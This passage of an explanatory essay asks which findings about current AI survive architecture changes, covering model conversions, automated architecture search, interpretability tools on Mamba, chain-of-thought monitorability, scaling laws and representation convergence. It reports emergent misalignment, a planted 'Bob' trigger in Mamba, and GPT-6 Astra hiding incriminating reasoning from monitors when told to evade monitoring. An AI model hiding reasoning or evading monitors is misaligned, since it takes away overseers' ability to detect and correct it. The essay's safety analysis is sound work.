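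The $4,000 covers only the conversion of Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had already trained on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.2 million hours on an H100 running at 40 percent of its full speed. At the hourly price Manifest paid, the original model would have cost more than $4 million, over a thousand times as much as the conversion. The $4,000 also excludes the research behind the new layer, any failed attempts, and the post-training that would turn Brumby into a useful assistant. Manifest's Jacob Buckman has said that nobody could train the model from scratch for that price.

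NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron, from August 2025, was a slower and more careful conversion. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B and froze its feed-forward layers while they searched for the attention layers that mattered most. The finished model has 2 billion parameters and 28 layers. Two layers kept full attention, two have local attention, and the other 24 have a new kind of running memory. The final training used about 400 billion tokens, roughly 2 percent of the number used to pretrain the original model.

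On MMLU-Pro, Jet-Nemotron scored 39.0, slightly above the 37.8 of Qwen3-1.7B, a newer transformer of similar size. For a 64,000-token text, it stored 154 megabytes, compared with 7,168 for Qwen3-1.7B. A chip running Jet-Nemotron could therefore serve many more requests at once, and it produced about 47 times as many tokens per second. This result is much better than Brumby's, but Jet-Nemotron is a much smaller model. MiniMax's hybrid also did well until the company tested it at a larger scale.

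Both conversions make it easier to remove attention from the finished model. They don't show that developers can do without the transformer, because each began with one. If conversion became the usual method, developers would still have to train a transformer first, even though the finished model would no longer be one. Hybrids trained from scratch, such as Kimi K3, don't need a transformer as a starting point. Conversion also leaves the other levels unchanged, since both teams used gradient descent and relied on earlier pretraining.

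### Automated research

Altenberg's arithmetic gives the chance that one attempt succeeds, so its consequences depend on how many attempts people can make. In the toy case, a random change to a component that affects five functions succeeds once in 120 attempts on average. A team that needs a month for each attempt would take an average of ten years to succeed. A system that made 1,773 attempts would succeed about 15 times on average, and about once even if the component affected nine functions. An automated system might also adjust the other parts to fit a core change before testing the result, which the toy case doesn't allow.

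Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran a search of that size. Their system, ASI-ARCH, uses language models to propose a design, write the code, correct errors and analyse the results. It began with DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, and trained each new design at 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. The 1,773 experiments took about 10,000 chip-hours, or less than six each.

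Of these designs, 1,350 (76 percent) did better than DeltaNet. This is weaker evidence against the claim that core changes rarely succeed than it seems, because the comparison was generous. After an initial phase, ASI-ARCH built each design on one of the ten best so far but still compared it with the original DeltaNet, so a change could make a design worse than its parent and still count as a success. The system also filtered out unsound proposals before training. In a later test with a different language model, only 37 percent of attempts produced a valid result.

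Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than existing linear attention. They then trained the best five at 1.3 billion:

| Model | Average accuracy on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 |
| Mamba-2 | 51.38 |
| Best of the five new designs | 52.01 |
| Worst of the five new designs | 51.11 |

The best design's gain was nearly three times Mamba-2's but still less than one percentage point, and picking the best of five designs exaggerates it. The five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests ASI-ARCH had used during the search, but by only 0.29 on new tests. They also needed 42 to 99 percent more memory than DeltaNet and trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly, so some of their advantage might disappear at equal training time.

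The best designs mostly combined gates, which control how much of a signal passes through, with convolutions, which blend each token with its neighbours. Both techniques are decades old. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each idea came from, it attributed about half of the ideas to published research and 10 percent to the system's own invention. For the 105 best designs, it attributed only 6.6 percent to the system's own invention.

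This could mean that familiar components are familiar because they work. The search tried stranger ideas, including some inspired by physics, and came back to what people were already using, so human researchers may not have missed much. But Xu and colleagues also started the search from familiar work, giving ASI-ARCH a library drawn from about 100 papers on linear attention, and they used a judge that scored each design partly on its elegance. They also fixed the rest of the model, the next-token objective, and gradient descent. Because the system could change only one component, the results don't show whether a different combination of all of them would be better.

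Language models also tend to suggest published ideas when they aren't restricted to one component. Khadangi (2026), in *Another Blueprint in the Wall*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, what architecture they would prefer. Across 60 sessions, they repeatedly described a similar system, with a lasting internal workspace, a variable amount of computation, separate memories, specialist modules and a step that checks the answer. Most of these features have clear precedents in published research.

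The agreement depended on Khadangi's prompt, which described an audience that included children and urged the model to be transparent with them. When he removed the children, the proposals varied much more and the common design disappeared. Nobody built or tested the proposals, so the study is evidence about how models respond to the prompt, not about which architecture would work.

The better argument that automation will loosen the core rests on future systems. Both studies used systems that are weaker than later ones will be, and ASI-ARCH already completed every step from idea to analysis without a person. If such systems could redesign the layers, the training method and the software together, neural networks and gradient descent would lose some of the protection they get from having developed side by side. A new design's lack of software would also matter less if an AI system could write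 it in a day.

Automation can equally well strengthen what already exists. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models improve programs, had sped up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini's training by 23 percent and cut total training time by 1 percent. This AI discovery is in use at the largest scale, and it made the existing approach slightly faster. An architecture designed by an AI system and adopted by a leading developer would be much stronger evidence that automation can loosen a level's hold. The developers of closed models disclose too little for outsiders to know whether one exists.

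Small experiments also don't remove the need for an expensive large one at the end. Pretraining Qwen3-14B took about 27 million times as much computation as each of ASI-ARCH's first tests, and some weaknesses appear only in large models. An automated system can propose a thousand new cores in a month, but someone still has to choose which gets a training run that costs millions of dollars.

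## Which conclusions about future AI depend on which level

A finding about today's AI systems will apply to later ones only if the later systems still have the part the finding depends on. When jets replaced piston engines, mechanics could no longer use what they knew about carburettors, but pilots could still use what they knew about stalls because the new planes still had wings.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers explicitly assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. Some of their conclusions depend on much less. For example, they expect future systems to rely on learning and search, and conclude that developers will need an accurate signal of whether an AI system's action is good or bad. This would be equally true of a transformer, Mamba or AlphaZero. The conclusion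 that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading it depends on much more staying the same.

### Nobody writes a trained system's goals

In a hand-written chess program, the programmer might write that a queen is worth nine pawns, and anyone who reads the code can see this. The developers of a neural network choose only the data and the score, and training finds parameters that score well on the data. Many sets of parameters can do equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, so we can't work out what a model will pursue from its code or its score alone.

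In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports this effect in the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma model families. Within a model, shifting the activations in one direction changed the behaviour in 21 to 51 of 115 cases, compared with at most 2 for random shifts of the same size. The result was clear in three families and borderline in Gemma. Researchers can therefore sometimes find a disposition that nobody wrote, but they have to look for it after training.

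This conclusion depends on the level of learned networks. It doesn't depend on the transformer, and it doesn't strictly depend on gradient descent, because evolution strategies also choose parameters only by how well the model scores. It would partly fail for the programs that FunSearch finds, since a programmer can read them even though nobody wrote them.

An explicit reward wouldn't solve the problem either. If a health assistant learned from its users' heart rates, as Silver and Sutton propose, everyone would know what the developers had rewarded, but the network might still learn to pursue something that was correlated with a lower heart rate during training, such as persuading users to rest all day.

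### Tools for looking inside

Researchers developed most of their tools for inspecting language models on transformers. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV, which have a running memory and no attention. All three tools use the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to:

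h_next = h + F(h)

Here h is the list before the layer and F(h) is what the layer adds.

- **Steering.** Researchers average h over answers that show some behaviour, subtract the average over answers that don't, and add the difference to h while the model runs. This changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 in a Mamba model and up to 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. It had little effect on flattery in either model.
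- **The tuned lens.** A small trained component converts h at a middle layer into a guess about the next token. The guesses improved from layer to layer in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in transformers.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier that reads h. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A probe trained only on easy questions with "Alice" could still pick out the right answers to hard questions with "Bob", scoring above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.

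The tools worked because Mamba and RWKV kept the residual stream. As Paulo and colleagues point out, the tuned lens requires only that each layer normalise its input and add its output to the stream. The residual stream is an interface between layers, so tools that read it may still work after attention is replaced, for the same reason that feed-forward layers do.

Tools that read other parts have done worse. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes probes that read the final running memory of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The probes gave the most common answer every time, so they had learned nothing useful. The model was about twenty times smaller than the one Paulo and colleagues probed, which may partly explain this.

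Attention knockout blocks a model's access to chosen earlier tokens to find out which ones it needs to recall a fact. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts the method to Mamba and finds that only some of the routes facts take through the model match those in transformers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits, groups of components that do a job together, in Mamba and a transformer. Their similarity was 0.78 in activations but only 0.23 in function, so similar activations don't guarantee that two models use them in the same way.

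Most people still call a mixture of experts a transformer, but its design complicates activation patching, a common method in which researchers replace some of a model's internal numbers with those from another run and see how the answer changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the replacement can also send tokens to different experts in later layers, which makes it hard to tell whether the new numbers or the new routing changed the answer.

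Researchers are adapting their tools to the new designs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that makes a model's internal numbers easier to interpret by breaking them down into features, only a few of which are active at once. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) extends the method to a Qwen 3.5 model that mixes running memory with attention. *WriteSAE* (2026) applies it to running memories and *DLM-Scope* (2026) to diffusion models. A change of architecture may therefore delay inspection rather than end it permanently, but developers could release a new kind of model before the tools for it are ready.

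### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) calls this lucky. About ten years ago, researchers expected AI agents to reason in lists of numbers. People could then have judged the agents only by their behaviour.

The luck is that models tend to write down what they are considering, and for hard problems they have to. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), information within a transformer moves only upwards through a limited number of layers, so to continue a longer chain of reasoning, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom layer.

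Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without passing through something people can read. For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation:

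depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 80 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the text's length adds only 80 steps. But if the model fed its internal numbers back into itself 500 times before writing a word, the depth would be 3.4 million. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

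The conclusion that long reasoning must appear in writing therefore depends mainly on text being the working medium. Replacing attention matters less, but Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi K3's running-memory layers give it more depth per layer than ordinary transformers have, which they consider somewhat concerning.

Training matters too, because a model can write reasoning that misleads people or that they can't follow. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list ways training can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behaviour, such as rewarding shorter reasoning or penalising whatever a monitor flags. They added a post-training objective that strengthens the statistical link between the reasoning and the answer. In three test models built to have this problem, it restored most or all of what a monitor could detect. It might work less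 well on a leading model, because the problem in the test models was created deliberately.

The two causes can be hard to separate, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

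Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, passing a token through the same layers several times. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", according to the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* His reply doesn't rule out an effect of depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before producing each word.

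Looped layers weaken the conclusion in another way. The post's author notes that a developer can train a model with a few loops and increase the number later. The research model Huginn ran with 64 loops, although its developers had rarely used that many in training. Hidden reasoning could therefore increase without a new design or another long training run.

### When hidden steps turn out to be readable

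DiffusionGemma looked like a large step away from readable reasoning. Between passes over a block of text, it keeps both its current guesses for the tokens and a list of numbers for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated a depth of up to 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between the steps, compared with 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model. (Their tool counts steps differently from Sheffield and colleagues' formula, so only the ratio of about 29 matters here.)

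They then rebuilt each list of numbers from only the tokens the model gave a probability above 3 percent. The model's scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed the same, so they didn't depend on the other tokens. More than 85 percent of the tokens used matched or resembled words that appeared at or near the same position in the final text. If we count such intermediate steps as readable, the depth is only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Monitors also did about equally well with both models.

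There were exceptions. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone reading only the finished text would have missed a step the answer depended on. Engels and colleagues also warn that future models may be less transparent, because DiffusionGemma's design pushes its internal numbers towards those that represent words, and future designs might not.

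*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examines two models that reason entirely in lists of numbers. When the hidden steps affected the answers, researchers could recover the expected reasoning for up to 65 to 93 percent of correct answers. When they didn't know the expected reasoning, they could still find a verified version of it for most correct answers, but for only a minority of wrong ones. This is a serious limitation because a monitor is most useful when something has gone wrong.

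Nobody knows how common hidden reasoning will become. For *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed about whether hidden reasoning would become dominant. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) can depend on the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that safety cases based on monitoring a model's written reasoning will work only if the most advanced systems "keep looking like LLMs".

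### Extrapolating from computation

Forecasters often assume that a model's error falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation:

error = E + A × C^−α

C is the computation, E is the part of the error that no amount of computation removes, A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast it falls. To use this formula for a future model, we need to know whether A and α will stay the same.

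The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the rate at which error falls with more computation. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating from LSTMs would therefore have been too pessimistic, increasingly so for larger models. Updates to the transformer's parts did not change this rate, so extrapolation is much safer when the architecture stays the same and only its parts change.

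The data also affect the rate. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast error falls with more training text from only two properties of the language: how quickly the link between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that α changed steadily as they trained transformers on increasingly simplified language. Both teams tested their ideas on transformers, so their results don't rule out an effect of architecture.

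In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that general mechanisms in today's language models fix the exponents, regardless of the details of the data and architecture. The coefficients (such as A) still vary. One of these mechanisms is an averaging effect across a transformer's layers, so a successor without such layers might follow a different curve. Liu and Gore themselves suggest that a better class of models may exist.

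Part of the forecast seems to hold when the architecture changes. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses more than 6,000 saved versions of models to compare error on one set of text with error on another. The choice of pretraining data affected this relationship most, and replacing a Llama design with Mamba had little or no effect. If a successor architecture learned from the same data and reached the same training error, we could probably predict its error on other text. We would still have to measure how much computation it needed to reach that training error.

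A new training objective causes a further problem, because its error may not measure the same thing as the old objective's error. For example, we can't directly compare a diffusion model's upper bound on error with the curve for next-token models.

### Properties that come from the data

If the data determine so much, some findings might survive a complete change of design. The best-known version of this idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if their architectures differ or one learns from pictures and another from text.

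One way to test this is to compare an item's nearest neighbours in two models. Suppose the three words closest to "cat" are "kitten", "dog" and "tiger" in one model, and "kitten", "dog" and "rabbit" in the other. Two of the three match. Other measures also compare the distances between all the items. This is a stricter test, because the same words can be closest to "cat" in both models but at different distances.

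*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, is more sceptical. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs and two 80-layer models offer 6,400, so larger models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

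Gröger and colleagues estimated how much similarity would arise by chance and corrected for it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that, after this correction, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared, while the trend towards shared neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed a real trend, so it remains unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

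*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that two models could have similar patterns because they picked up the same accidental correlations in their data, and that similarity alone doesn't show what the patterns represent.

Shared neighbours would help researchers find a familiar concept in an unfamiliar model, but wouldn't show what the model does with it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models can agree in their representations and still disagree in their reasoning. Similarly, Mamba's circuits resembled a transformer's in their numbers but not in their function. The convergence evidence therefore gives some reason to expect probes to transfer, though little reason to think two models will have the same goals.

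### A successor without attention or written reasoning

Suppose a developer replaces attention with a running memory in every layer. The new model still learns from human text by gradient descent and still answers in words, but it reasons by passing lists of numbers back into itself. The findings about today's models would then fare as follows:

| Finding about today's models | For the successor | Reason |
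|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the model's goals, and they are hard to read | Stands | It is still a trained network |
| Steering, lenses and probes work on the residual stream | Test again | They worked on Mamba, but not on a model that reasons this way |
| Attention patterns show which earlier tokens a layer used | Falls | There is no attention |
| Long reasoning has to appear in text | Falls | The model can continue its reasoning without writing |
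| Training error predicts error on other text | Test again, but likely to stand | Switching to Mamba hardly changed this relationship |
| More computation lowers error at the known rate | Test again | LSTMs and transformers improved at different rates |

Like Engels and colleagues, the developer could test whether the hidden reasoning is readable by reducing each list of numbers to a few words and measuring whether the model performs worse. If it does, the model was using information that the words left out. The developer would have to train the new design at several sizes to extrapolate its performance.

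If the developer replaced only attention, the model would still have to write down long reasoning, and researchers would mainly need new tools for the running memory. If the developer instead kept every part of the transformer but let it feed its internal numbers back into itself, most people would still call it a transformer, but the change would matter more to anyone who relies on reading the model's reasoning.
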